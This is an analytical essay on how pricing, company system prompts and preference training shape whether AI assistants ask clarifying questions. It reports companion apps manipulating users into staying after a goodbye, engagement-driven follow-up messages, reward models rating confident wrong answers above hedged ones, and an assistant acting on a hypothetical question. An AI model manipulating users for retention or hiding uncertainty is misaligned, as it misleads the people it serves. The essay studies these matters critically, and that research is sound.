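The gains and losses considered so far are all the user's, but the company decides how the assistant behaves, and a question affects the company differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 3% of users who are asked a question give up on the task, and that each user who gives up costs the company $2. A question then costs the company $0.06 on average.

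Suppose also that a wrong result raises the chance of losing a customer by one percentage point, and that a customer is worth $20. Asking prevents an error in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, so it saves the company 0.18 × 0.01 × $20 = $0.036. The company is better off if the assistant doesn't ask. Over 1,000 tasks, the figures are:

| | Cost of asking | Saving from asking | Net effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
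| Users | 1,000 minutes | 10,800 minutes | 9,800 minutes saved |
| Company | $60 | $36 | $24 lost |

The company gains $24 by leaving out the question, and its users lose about 163 hours. The table omits what the 30 users who give up would lose by not finishing their task, but each would have to lose more than five hours to reverse the result.

With these figures, the user benefits from a question if the guess has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong, and the company benefits if the chance is more than 33%. They disagree only about guesses between these thresholds, which are probably right but risky enough that the user would want to be asked. The assistant could also ask too much if only one user in a thousand gave up when asked. The company would then gain from asking about guesses that were 98.5% likely to be right, which would waste the user's time.

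If a wrong result raised the chance of losing a customer by more than about 1.7 percentage points, the company in the example would want the assistant to ask. It would also want this if customers stayed longer and were worth $40 each, because asking would then save the company $0.072, more than it costs. Damage to the company's reputation could have the same effect, since each unhappy customer might put off others. Refunds or legal liability would make the company bear some of the user's loss directly, and an average of about 14 cents per wrong result would be enough to change the decision.

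But the company loses a customer over a wrong result only if the customer notices the mistake and blames the assistant. Suppose that 2% of customers who do both leave. If all customers who get a wrong result did both, the company would gain from asking, but if only half did, just 1% would leave and it would gain from not asking. A manager who blames the offer for a poor response, or who finds the mistake but blames a badly worded request, gives the company less reason to prevent the next one, although the mistake does just as much harm.

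### Why effort goes to what a company measures

Even if asking questions would be profitable, the company may not realise it, because it sees users give up after a question long before it sees customers leave over a bad result.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only part of someone's work. It mentions the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

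Their model of a home renovation shows how this happens. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and can divide that effort in any way. A job finished on time but without any care is worth nothing to the homeowner.

If the homeowner pays a fixed fee, the contractor has no financial reason to favour punctuality over care and is willing to divide effort between them as the homeowner prefers. A bonus for punctuality makes finishing early pay more than taking care, so the contractor puts all the effort into finishing early and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus in this model is therefore zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind an uncertain income.

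If managers judge an assistant's design team by how many tasks the assistant completes and how quickly, the team can easily improve both figures by cutting the assistant's questions. Working out which questions users need takes research, and the benefit may not appear in either figure. The team may therefore neglect this work even if everyone on it thinks that understanding users is important.

The model's conclusion is less convincing for simple requests. An assistant can sort a list alphabetically without learning more about the user, so rewarding speed does little harm. The two kinds of work can also support each other, and Holmstrom and Milgrom then find more reason to reward the part the employer can measure. For example, teaching the assistant to check past mailings would speed up the work and improve the results.

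Where speed and quality compete, a company could put less weight on speed or get better at measuring quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay workers by the piece often also check quality carefully. They also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong financial incentives only for the first. An AI company could have separate staff ask users, some time after a task, whether the result was what they wanted, and not judge those staff on how fast the assistant works.

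## Do the ways assistants earn money favour fewer questions?

How a company charges for its assistant partly determines whether it loses money when the assistant asks a question. Depending on the pricing, either the company or the user pays for work wasted on a wrong guess.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, has used three kinds of charge for its coding assistant, Copilot. Copilot Pro subscribers pay a flat $10 a month for short code suggestions as they type. Until June 2026, the subscription also included a monthly allowance of requests for conversations and longer tasks. GitHub (2026) then replaced that allowance with a charge per token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes.

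Suppose a coding task costs the seller $1 in computing, and the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong and having to redo the whole task. A question and its answer cost 2 cents in computing and always prevent the error. Guessing then costs the seller $1.20 on average, and asking costs $1.02. Suppose also that a seller who charges by the token charges twice its computing cost, and one who charges by the request gets 4 cents for each message the user sends.

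| How the user pays | Effect of asking on the user's bill | Effect of asking on the seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | None | 18 cents more |
| Per token | 36 cents less | 18 cents less |
| Per request | 3.2 cents more | 21.2 cents more |

These figures are invented, except for the 4 cents, which was GitHub's price for an extra request. They leave out the user's time and the chance that a question drives the user away. But they show that only the seller who charges by the token makes more money when the agent guesses wrong.

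### Subscriptions, tokens and requests

A seller that charges a flat fee pays for wasted work, so it has a reason to have the assistant ask questions before starting a long task. GitHub was in a similar position under its old terms, when a user could pay the same for a quick answer as for a session of several hours, and it says it absorbed much of the growing cost of the long sessions. For a short answer, though, asking first saves very little computing, and the seller probably cares more about whether the user will tolerate the question.

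Research services fit this reasoning. When OpenAI launched its deep research agent in 2025, ChatGPT usually asked a few questions before it began a search that could last half an hour. In its guide for developers, OpenAI described the questions as a way to get more relevant results. They may also have saved OpenAI money, though this is an inference from the cost of a long search.

Users who are billed by the token pay for an assistant's wrong guesses. GitHub warns customers that a vague prompt forces the agent to infer what they want, which often leads to retries and work beyond the original task. It recommends planning a task before the agent starts to write code. If GitHub makes a profit on tokens, this advice reduces its income in the short run, but it may also keep customers who would otherwise cancel after spending their credits on failed attempts. GitHub also tells customers to define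 the task clearly and describe the finished result, which leaves users to remove the ambiguity themselves.

A question asked late in a task can be expensive under this arrangement. When the user replies, the model has to process the earlier conversation again. GitHub usually charges only 10% of the normal price for cached material, but the cache lasts 24 hours with OpenAI's models and one hour with most others. Suppose an agent using one of those other models stops to ask a question after reading $2 worth of files. Processing them again costs 20 cents if the user replies within the hour, and $2 after the weekend.

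Charging per request made the cost of answering a question much more obvious. Under the old terms, which GitHub still applies to some annual subscribers, each message from the user counts as a request, but the agent's own actions don't. The agent can open files and test code for an hour on a single request. If it stops to ask a question, the user's reply uses another request, and so does any comment the user makes to steer the work. Copilot Pro includes 300 requests a month, and a message to one of the more capable models can count as several.

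mindspark's *Ask Questions* (2026) is a developer's account of getting around this charge. The developer often asked the model to restate a request and wait for confirmation, which doubled the number of requests used. So the developer wrote a small program that the agent could run during its work to put questions to the user and collect the answers. Copilot counted this as one of the agent's own actions, and the whole exchange used one request.

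This is direct evidence that pricing discouraged a useful exchange, but it comes from one person, and the pressure was on the user rather than on GitHub. Once a subscriber had used up the monthly allowance, GitHub earned more from extra replies, so the pricing gave it no obvious reason to make Copilot ask fewer questions.

### When silence counts as a solved problem

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges businesses for its AI agent, Fin, according to the results Fin gets. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, said in an interview with the payments company Stripe, *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, that "the value comes from the outcome, not the activity". This pricing seems to give Intercom good reason to have Fin find out what a customer's problem is. But Intercom has to decide what counts as a result, and it often can't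 tell whether a customer who stops replying is satisfied.

Intercom charges businesses $49 a month for Fin, which includes 50 outcomes, and $0.99 for each additional outcome. The most common outcome is probably a *resolution*, in which the customer either confirms that Fin's answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. If a customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of an answer, Intercom assumes that Fin resolved the problem and charges for it. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer stops replying after Fin asks a clarifying question.

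Suppose 100 customers send a vague complaint to a business that has used up its included outcomes. If Fin answers at once, it helps 60 of them. Of the other 40, 20 ask for a person and 20 give up without replying. Intercom charges $79.20 for 80 resolutions, including the 20 customers who gave up and still have their problem.

Now suppose Fin asks a question first. If 10 customers don't reply, 85 get the right answer and 5 ask for a person, Intercom earns $84.15, more than it would if Fin guessed. But if 20 don't reply and 75 get the right answer, Intercom earns $74.25. That is $4.95 less than if Fin had guessed, even though 15 more customers get the right answer.

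Some of Intercom's rules reduce this problem. Intercom cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It also doesn't charge when Fin detects that a customer is frustrated and passes the conversation to a person. But according to Intercom's help page, if a frustrated customer simply leaves after an answer, the conversation still counts as a resolution.

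There is no evidence here that Intercom has made Fin ask fewer questions because of this. Businesses would reasonably object to paying for a question that nobody answered, so the rule about silence may only be an attempt to charge fairly. Businesses can also complain or cancel if they find they are paying for customers Fin didn't help.

Intercom can earn money from the questions Fin asks when it works in sales. It charges $9.99 when Fin matches a potential buyer to criteria that a business has set, and $0.99 when Fin rules one out. To do this, Fin has to learn something about people, perhaps their budget or company size. But the questions are meant to help the business decide whether a person is worth pursuing, and the answers may not help that person get what they want.

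### Shopping agents

A company that takes a commission on purchases has the same interest in a quick checkout as a shop with one-click buying. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and charged merchants a small fee for each completed purchase. Suppose the fee is $1.20 and a question from the assistant makes five in every hundred buyers give up. The company then loses $6 in fees per hundred buyers. If it refunds merchants' fees on returned goods, the question recovers that loss by preventing five returns. If it keeps the fees, it earns just as much from a purchase the buyer regrets.

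OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Its newer product, ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026 for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro and lets agents pay without seeing the buyer's card details. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026) that buyers check the items, the total and the card before every purchase, then approve it with a method such as a fingerprint or face scan.

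OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents this check as a selling point, although shoppers tend to be least patient at the checkout. OpenAI takes no share of the purchases for now, so a commission can't explain how the product works today. The shop still earns money from the sale, and OpenAI may gain if the service attracts subscribers. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payments, told CNBC that when people find something they want to buy, the company wants "to get them through to that endpoint".

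Constantin adds that OpenAI expects users will eventually leave purchases entirely to their agents, within limits on spending, categories of goods or periods of time. A buyer would then have fewer chances to notice that the agent had misunderstood.

Several companies have published protocols, which are shared rules for how agents, shops and payment companies exchange information. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta, the agent shows the buyer a checkout and collects their choices. In OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, ChatGPT updates the order with the shop as the buyer changes the items, delivery or discounts.

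The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* (January 2026 version), another set of rules for agents and shops, lets an agent fill the cart and choose a delivery address. But the agent must then send the user to an ordinary screen, not controlled by a language model, to review the details and place the order.

A later version of the Universal Commerce Protocol describes when a shop should involve the buyer. An agent can correct an invalid phone number itself, but the buyer has to choose a delivery time or review an unusually expensive order. A draft of the protocol says that when nothing is left to resolve, the company running the agent can complete the purchase through software. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, gives agents a tool that submits the payment and places the order unless the shop requires the buyer's involvement. The company running the agent may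 still ask the buyer to confirm before it uses such a tool, so these rules don't show that buyers have lost their final check.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two forms of approval. If the buyer is present, they approve the exact order and payment. If not, they approve constraints in advance, and the agent chooses and approves an order for them. The shop checks that the order meets every constraint on the goods, and the payment companies check the constraints on the payment.

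Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to buy 500 envelopes for less than $60, to arrive by Friday. The agent finds some for $45 that arrive on Thursday, but they are too small for the catalogue. The order meets the price limit and the deadline, so it passes every check. If the manager had been present, a screen showing the size might have prevented the mistake, as long as the manager read it and remembered how big the catalogue was.

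AP2 does not specify how the agent finds out what the buyer wants. The protocol mainly proves what a buyer authorised, which is useful in a dispute about an order, but the proof contains only the details somebody thought to include. An agent can still learn what the buyer wants while writing the constraints. If the agent had asked the manager "Does it matter what size they are?" at that stage, the manager would have had a reason to mention the catalogue.

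### How agents choose between offers

Shopping agents can also choose badly when they know exactly what a customer wants. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. Microsoft ran the project with a researcher from Arizona State University. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

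Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase counted as satisfactory only if it included all of them. The simulation valued a satisfactory purchase at twice the usual price of the items and an unsatisfactory one at nothing. A customer who paid $10 for a meal that usually cost $10 therefore gained $10 if the purchase was satisfactory and lost $10 if it was not.

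The shopping agents had to find businesses, ask them about prices and features, and choose an offer. When the search showed them the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. But all the models usually accepted the first offer they received (60% to 100% of the time) and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

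More choice also led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Only Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted them all, and this did not improve its results.

The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The agents had no commission to earn, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes rather than conflicting interests. So an agent that settles for the first acceptable offer isn't necessarily serving the company that built it.

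The preference for quick offers could still discourage questions in a real market. A contractor that asks whether a customer wants the old tiles removed will send its offer later than one that guesses. If the customer's agent takes the first offer, the contractor that asked loses the job. The experiment did not test this, but it follows from how the agents behaved. Asking the customer to confirm at the end wouldn't help much, because the customer would see only the offer the agent had chosen.

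### Questions that keep people talking

Advertising can give a company a reason to make its assistant ask more questions. Early in 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free plan and its cheap Go plan. Inquisitr reports 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, so about one in twelve pays. Each extra exchange with a user who doesn't pay is another chance to show an advertisement. Users' answers to the assistant's questions can also make advertising more valuable, since someone who mentions a budget and a destination is easier to match with a hotel.

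Companies are also bringing conversation into advertisements. In September 2026, Google announced a US test of a feature that answers questions inside YouTube advertisements (Yokota, *When AI Helps You Shop, How Do You Confirm an Order*, 2026). Viewers may learn something useful, but the advertiser also gets more of their time.

Many assistants end an answer with an offer to do something else, such as turning the answer into a table. These offers usually come after the assistant has decided what the request meant, even though they look like clarifying questions. If a user asks for help cleaning up a customer list for a mailing, "Would you like some tips for writing a subject line?" doesn't help the assistant clean up the list. Some closing offers do help with elicitation. For example, "Should I make a separate list of customers who have stopped buying?" might reveal what the mailing is for.

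A company that earns money from attention could therefore have an assistant that guesses what users want at the start, to give them a quick answer, and asks many questions at the end. Users would answer many questions but have little influence on the work. This is a prediction from the incentives, and nobody has shown that advertising has had this effect on a general assistant.

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, provide better evidence. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the app tried to keep the user there, for example by asking why they were leaving so soon or whether they wanted to see a photograph. In experiments, such replies produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. People stayed mainly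 out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more inclined to stop using the app.

Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, has encouraged a milder form of this. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked Meta guidelines for training the company's customisable chatbots to send people unprompted follow-up messages. A chatbot could send one within two weeks of a conversation if the person had sent at least five messages, and had to stop if the person ignored the first follow-up. The guidelines listed user retention, a commercial goal, as one of the aims.

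OpenAI has publicly promised to resist this pressure. It pledged not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent when it announced its advertising plans in January 2026. In August 2025, it had written that it cared more about whether people left having done what they came to do, and that it looked at whether they came back each day, week or month. Measuring return visits, as Bing does by counting sessions per user, is better than rewarding long conversations, but it misses mistakes that users don't notice.

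## What do AI companies tell their assistants about asking?

Pricing can give a company reasons to want its assistant to ask more questions or fewer, but this affects users only if the company acts on those reasons. One place to check is the written instructions that companies give their models. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps, and OpenAI publishes a long statement of how its models should behave. Both also suggest wording to developers who build products on their models.

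### Anthropic's prompts for Claude

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with a section in its system prompt about when to act and when to ask. The previous model's prompt, from February, had no such section, according to the blog post *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic published the full system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in English on an Indonesian page, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). In it, the company tells Claude that when a request leaves out minor details, the person usually wants a reasonable attempt "now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example because the user has mentioned an attachment that isn't there. It should try a search, a calendar or another tool before asking if that might settle the ambiguity. Once it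 has started a task, it should finish rather than stop partway.

Anthropic's reason for not asking applies only to minor details, but its rule applies to every request that Claude could somehow answer, including many where an important detail is missing. For example, whether lapsed customers stay on the shop's list is not minor, but Claude could clean the list without knowing, so under a literal reading of the rule it should go ahead. The instruction to use tools first might prevent a mistake in the mailing if Claude can open the shop's earlier ones.

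A wrong attempt does little harm in a chat, where the user can read it and reject it. But the same prompt told Claude that when a user wants a message sent or a document updated, it should look for a connected service that can do it, and offer a draft only if there isn't one. A draft would let the user correct a wrong guess before anyone else saw it. The app may still ask for approval before it sends anything, though these requests often don't show what the assistant has misunderstood.

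Anthropic soon dropped the section. It is absent from the 28 May prompt in the company's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), the June prompt in its *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the autumn prompts in its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). By 30 October, Anthropic had also removed it from Opus 4.7's prompt.

An older and milder rule has outlasted it. In 2025, Anthropic was already telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to do their best with an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and to try not to ask more than one question per response. Nearly the same sentence appears in all the later prompts:

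| Model and date of prompt | Section on acting and clarifying | Try to answer before asking | Use tools before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.7, 9 November 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | No | Yes | No |

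So Anthropic still wants Claude to attempt an answer first, but these later prompts no longer restrict opening questions to requests that Claude can't answer. The section may have become unnecessary because Anthropic trained newer models to behave as it described. That wouldn't explain why Anthropic also removed it from Opus 4.7's prompt, unless it retrained that model too. The later prompt is more concise in many other places, so Anthropic may have decided that the one-sentence rule was enough.

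In the autumn prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, Anthropic also instructs Claude to ask for a child's age and weight when someone wants to know how much over-the-counter medicine to give the child and mentions neither. Anthropic explains that a small error can cause real harm to infants and toddlers. Weighing the question's value against the inconvenience of answering it would lead to the same advice.

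Under the November prompt for Opus 5, Claude handles voting differently. If a person wants help deciding how to vote but hasn't shared any views, Claude gives a short, neutral summary of the choices and then asks what matters most to them. The person gets something useful at once, and Claude can use the reply to tailor the rest of its help.

These prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to the service developers use to access the models, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Willison (2026) adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Those are the products where a wrong guess about what the user wants is most likely to change somebody's files.

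Even for the chat apps, the published text is incomplete, because it leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. In April, Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found one called "ask_user_input_v0". The tool was apparently, from its name, made for asking users questions, while Anthropic was also telling Claude not to interview them. Its description may contain more guidance on when to ask than the prompt does.

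### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI's guides offer wording that developers can copy into their own instructions. The *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (November 2025) reports that the model sometimes stopped before finishing a long task, and suggests telling it to be "extremely biased for action". Under the suggested wording, if an instruction is somewhat ambiguous, the model should assume it should make the change. If the user asks whether to do something and the model thinks the answer is yes, it should do it without waiting to be told.

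In a sample personality from the same guide, a customer-service agent should help people make progress "with as little friction as possible" and show respect by keeping things moving.

But OpenAI did not want the model to guess everything. In an example about restaurant bookings, the developer tells the model never to guess the name or the time, the two fields the booking tool requires, and to ask for whichever is missing. The tool has no field for the number of guests, so nothing in the example prompts the model to ask about it. The example is simplified, but it shows how an assistant can ask for everything a form needs and still not find out what the customer wants.

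A year later, an OpenAI model sometimes waited when developers wanted it to continue. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For longer tasks, it recommends letting the model make reasonable assumptions and keep working.

The suggested wording tells the model not to end its turn with a plan, an offer or a request for a routine decision if it could take the next step itself. It should stop to clarify only in these cases:

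- the scope of the task changes significantly
- something concrete blocks the work
- the user needs to make a decision
- the next step is destructive or can't be undone

The model should also make sure that it has authorisation for what it does and tell the user about any assumptions.

Under the 2025 wording, an assistant could delete the shop's lapsed customers because the request was only somewhat ambiguous. Under the 2026 wording, it would have to stop before deleting them from the only copy of the list. It could instead save a new file and tell the manager it had left them out, which would at least allow an objection. OpenAI still pushes the model to act, but now puts more conditions on how it acts.

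Whether an agent asks depends largely on which passage a developer copies. OpenAI offers another passage that mentions only destructive or irreversible steps as reasons to hold back. In a third, OpenAI tells the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and not second-guess itself or give a partial answer unless it has no way to proceed. An agent with only that third instruction might never ask about the lapsed customers, because it could always save a new file and continue.

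OpenAI also says that a developer can give GPT-6.2 an *asynchronous* question tool, which lets the model send the user a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the shop, the assistant could ask about lapsed customers, then merge duplicates and correct misspelt towns while it waits.

The tool makes asking more worthwhile, since much of the drawback of asking is that the agent has to pause. It doesn't help once all the remaining work depends on the answer.

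Anthropic gives developers similar advice. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5* notes that a single request on a hard task can take many minutes and that the model can work on its own for hours. With runs that long, an agent that stops in the first minute to ask something trivial may waste a whole night, and one that misunderstands the task may spend the night doing the wrong work. Anthropic suggests telling the model to pause for users only when it faces a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or a need for "input that only they can provide".

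That last exception is broader than anything in the April prompt for the chat app. Only the manager knows what Monday's mailing is for, so if an agent following this advice notices that it doesn't know, it should ask, then end its turn and wait for the reply. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that prompts written for Fable 5 should also work well with the newer model, so developers have little reason to drop the wording.

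### OpenAI's Model Spec

The *Model Spec* covers OpenAI's models in general rather than one product. By default, the models should assume what an average, reasonable person would want, and weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. This works well when most people want the same thing, but badly for a user who wants something less usual, such as the shop's manager.

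Among the risks of AI systems, OpenAI (2025) describes an example similar to the shop's customer list, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. OpenAI classes this as misaligned goals, along with assistants that obey malicious instructions hidden in a website. To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". So OpenAI treats asking as a matter of safety as well as convenience. The document's October 2026 revision added a warning against models that privately decide what people want, which supports the same view.

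Developers can override much of this. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with fixed rules first, followed by its own system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and, last, guidelines. Developers and users can override guidelines without explicitly saying so, and OpenAI prefers to make as many of its instructions guidelines as possible. A developer who tells a model never to interrupt customers can therefore override a default about when to ask, unless a higher rule applies.

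OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to do worse in an open market. That is plausible for rules that users can see, such as a refusal to discuss certain topics, but less so for a rule against asking questions, because a user who gets a wrong result may not know that the assistant could have asked.

The *Model Spec* also doesn't show how the models behave in practice, since OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. How often deployed agents ask has to be measured separately.

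### Why companies write these instructions

The phrase "not to be interviewed first" could be a commercial decision presented as a fact about users, an accurate account of what users want, or both, and the wording doesn't show which. Quick answers make an assistant more attractive, and Anthropic gave no evidence for its claim about what people typically want. But Anthropic could have written the same sentence after asking thousands of users and finding that most of them disliked opening questions.

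Programmers discussing Willison's article on the forum Hacker News argued about Anthropic's motive. One suggested that the company wanted to sell more tokens, since an assistant that guesses wrong has to do the work again. Another replied that asking uses more tokens too.

The theory about selling tokens doesn't fit this instruction well, because the prompt applies only to the chat apps, which people mostly use free or for a flat subscription. A subscriber who runs out of allowance after several of the assistant's wrong guesses might move to a more expensive plan, but might also cancel.

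Another commercial explanation in the thread is harder to dismiss. An early question sometimes makes a user realise that their whole approach is wrong and abandon the conversation. One commenter was glad to have found this out early, but suspected that the abandoned session would look like a failure in Anthropic's statistics. If Anthropic judges prompts by how many conversations users continue, it could unintentionally discourage useful questions. Nobody outside the company knows whether it judges prompts this way.

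Companies also use system prompts to correct their models' behaviour. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, reads many changes as quick fixes for habits that training failed to remove, such as overuse of the word "honestly". The section on acting and clarifying may be one of these fixes. One commenter on Hacker News found Opus 4.7 better than its predecessor at clarifying, and another guessed that Anthropic had trained it to ask more, overdone it, and used the prompt to make it ask less. OpenAI is more explicit, and presents its suggested wording for GPT-6.2 as a response to behaviour it has seen in the models.

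If that is right, an instruction to ask less doesn't show that the assistant ends up asking too little. It may bring a model that would otherwise ask constantly down to a sensible level. The effect depends on how the model would behave without the instruction, which readers can't tell from the published text.

Breunig also points out that earlier prompts told Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it, and that Anthropic removed this passage from the prompt for Fable 5.1. Breunig suggests that the passage may have made conversations end too abruptly or, at worst, reduced use and retention, and would like to see the data behind the decision. The November prompt for Opus 5 still includes a separate instruction not to detain people who are ready to leave.

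More capable assistants have another reason to ask less, since one that can check a calendar doesn't need to ask when a meeting starts. But better models may also make the remaining questions more important. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes Fable as the first model with which the quality of the work depends mainly on how well the user can clarify what the model doesn't know. The more work Claude does, the more gaps in its knowledge it encounters, and it fills each one with its best guess. Planning ahead doesn't remove all of these gaps, because some appear only deep into the work.

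Several people in the Hacker News thread said they wanted the opposite of Anthropic's instruction. One requires the model to interview them before every project and save the answers in a file that overrides the plan. Another tells the model to ask instead of assuming, and has had to correct or redo less work since. A third complained that Claude treats questions as orders and, when asked what would happen if someone flipped a big red switch, flips it. But another user replied that they often phrase requests as leading questions and want Claude to act on them.

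The commenters are experienced programmers who chose to respond to a change they had just read about, so their comments don't show what most users prefer. Many were also describing Claude Code, which has a different prompt. Their comments do show that one default can't suit everybody. A user who wants to be asked questions can say so in their own instructions, but some commenters said Claude often ignored theirs. A user who doesn't realise the assistant is guessing has no reason to write such an instruction.

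## Does training teach models not to ask?

A system prompt adjusts habits a model already has, many of which come from training. After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it on examples of good replies and then on preference data. Raters usually produce these data by choosing between two possible next replies to the same conversation. Developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. When the raters are human, this is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

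Developers also reward models for correct answers to maths and programming problems. Both kinds of training could make a model less likely to ask questions, but for different reasons.

### Why a rater might choose the guess

Suppose a rater has to choose between two replies to the shop manager's request to clean up the customer list. Suppose also that of ten managers who send this request, seven want lapsed customers removed and three want them kept, and that one of the ten has gone home and won't answer a question.

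| | Finished list without the lapsed customers | "Should customers who have stopped buying stay on the list?" |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater sees | A complete piece of work | No work yet |
| Managers who get the right list | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The rater sees only the first row. The list looks finished and has no visible mistakes, while the question looks like a delay. If most raters choose the list, training favours the guess, even though the question would serve more managers.

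In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggested that this is why assistants so often settle on one meaning of an ambiguous request. They called it speculation, but other research supports parts of it.

Rating instructions can favour replies that complete the task over replies that ask a question. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open preference dataset, instructed raters to mark a reply as much better than another if it follows all the user's instructions and the other doesn't. A rater who took this literally would mark down a question, because it hasn't yet done what the user asked. The instructions also penalise major mistakes, but a silent assumption doesn't look like a mistake to a rater who doesn't know what the user meant.

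Raters may not think much about what a request leaves out, either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked how 300 people read pairs of replies from one of Anthropic's public datasets. The raters went back to the request in only 26% of cases, and to the reply they chose in 38%. In one item, a user wanted interesting flavourings for beef patties. In one reply, the assistant wondered whether the user wanted something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. A rater rejected that reply in favour of one that claimed mayonnaise is used as a weapon. One person's choice shows only that such choices get into the data.

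Reward models have a related bias against hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of uncertainty to answers and found that every reward model tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones. An assistant that hedges, like one that asks a question, admits that something is missing.

### What preference training changed

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people and GPT-3.5 do three things that help reach a shared understanding: ask what someone meant, ask for more detail, and show that they have understood. The study used 300 conversations in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote its own message from the same history. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the person's to do any of these things. In the emotional support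 conversations, people asked for clarification in about 3% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested ten versions from each stage. More training on example replies did not change how closely the model matched people's use of these moves, but more preference training made the match worse for all three.

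A worse match means that the model made these moves at different points in the conversation from the people, not necessarily that it asked fewer questions. After preference training, Mistral asked for more detail in 16% of messages, down from 20%. It asked for clarification in 0.93% of messages, up from 0.47%, but that difference could be due to chance. The clearest evidence of a drop comes from Llama models that other researchers had trained on human ratings. Their use of the three moves fell by an average of 7% or 12%, depending on the training method. These drops are small compared with the gap between GPT-3.5 and people, so preference training may explain only part of that gap, though the figures come from different models.

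Shaikh and colleagues found that the preferred replies in the preference data for Mistral were less likely to contain a question than the rejected ones (13.8% versus 18.4%). The count includes every kind of question, even a closing offer of more help, and a language model had judged the replies.

A follow-up, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), examined real conversations with OpenAI's models and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6%. But people playing the assistant in a separate set of conversations also asked in only 2% of turns. How often users had to repair a misunderstanding is more informative. The rates at which they corrected the assistant or reworded a request add up to 23% of turns with a model and 7% with a person, although the tasks differed.

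### What a rater's choice means

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' choices often don't reflect preferences, although preference training assumes they do. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people readily answer questions they have no opinion about. A rating may express a genuine preference, a view the rater made up on the spot, or no view at all. It may also depend on how the rater understands a word such as "helpful", which can mean informative to one person and comforting to another.

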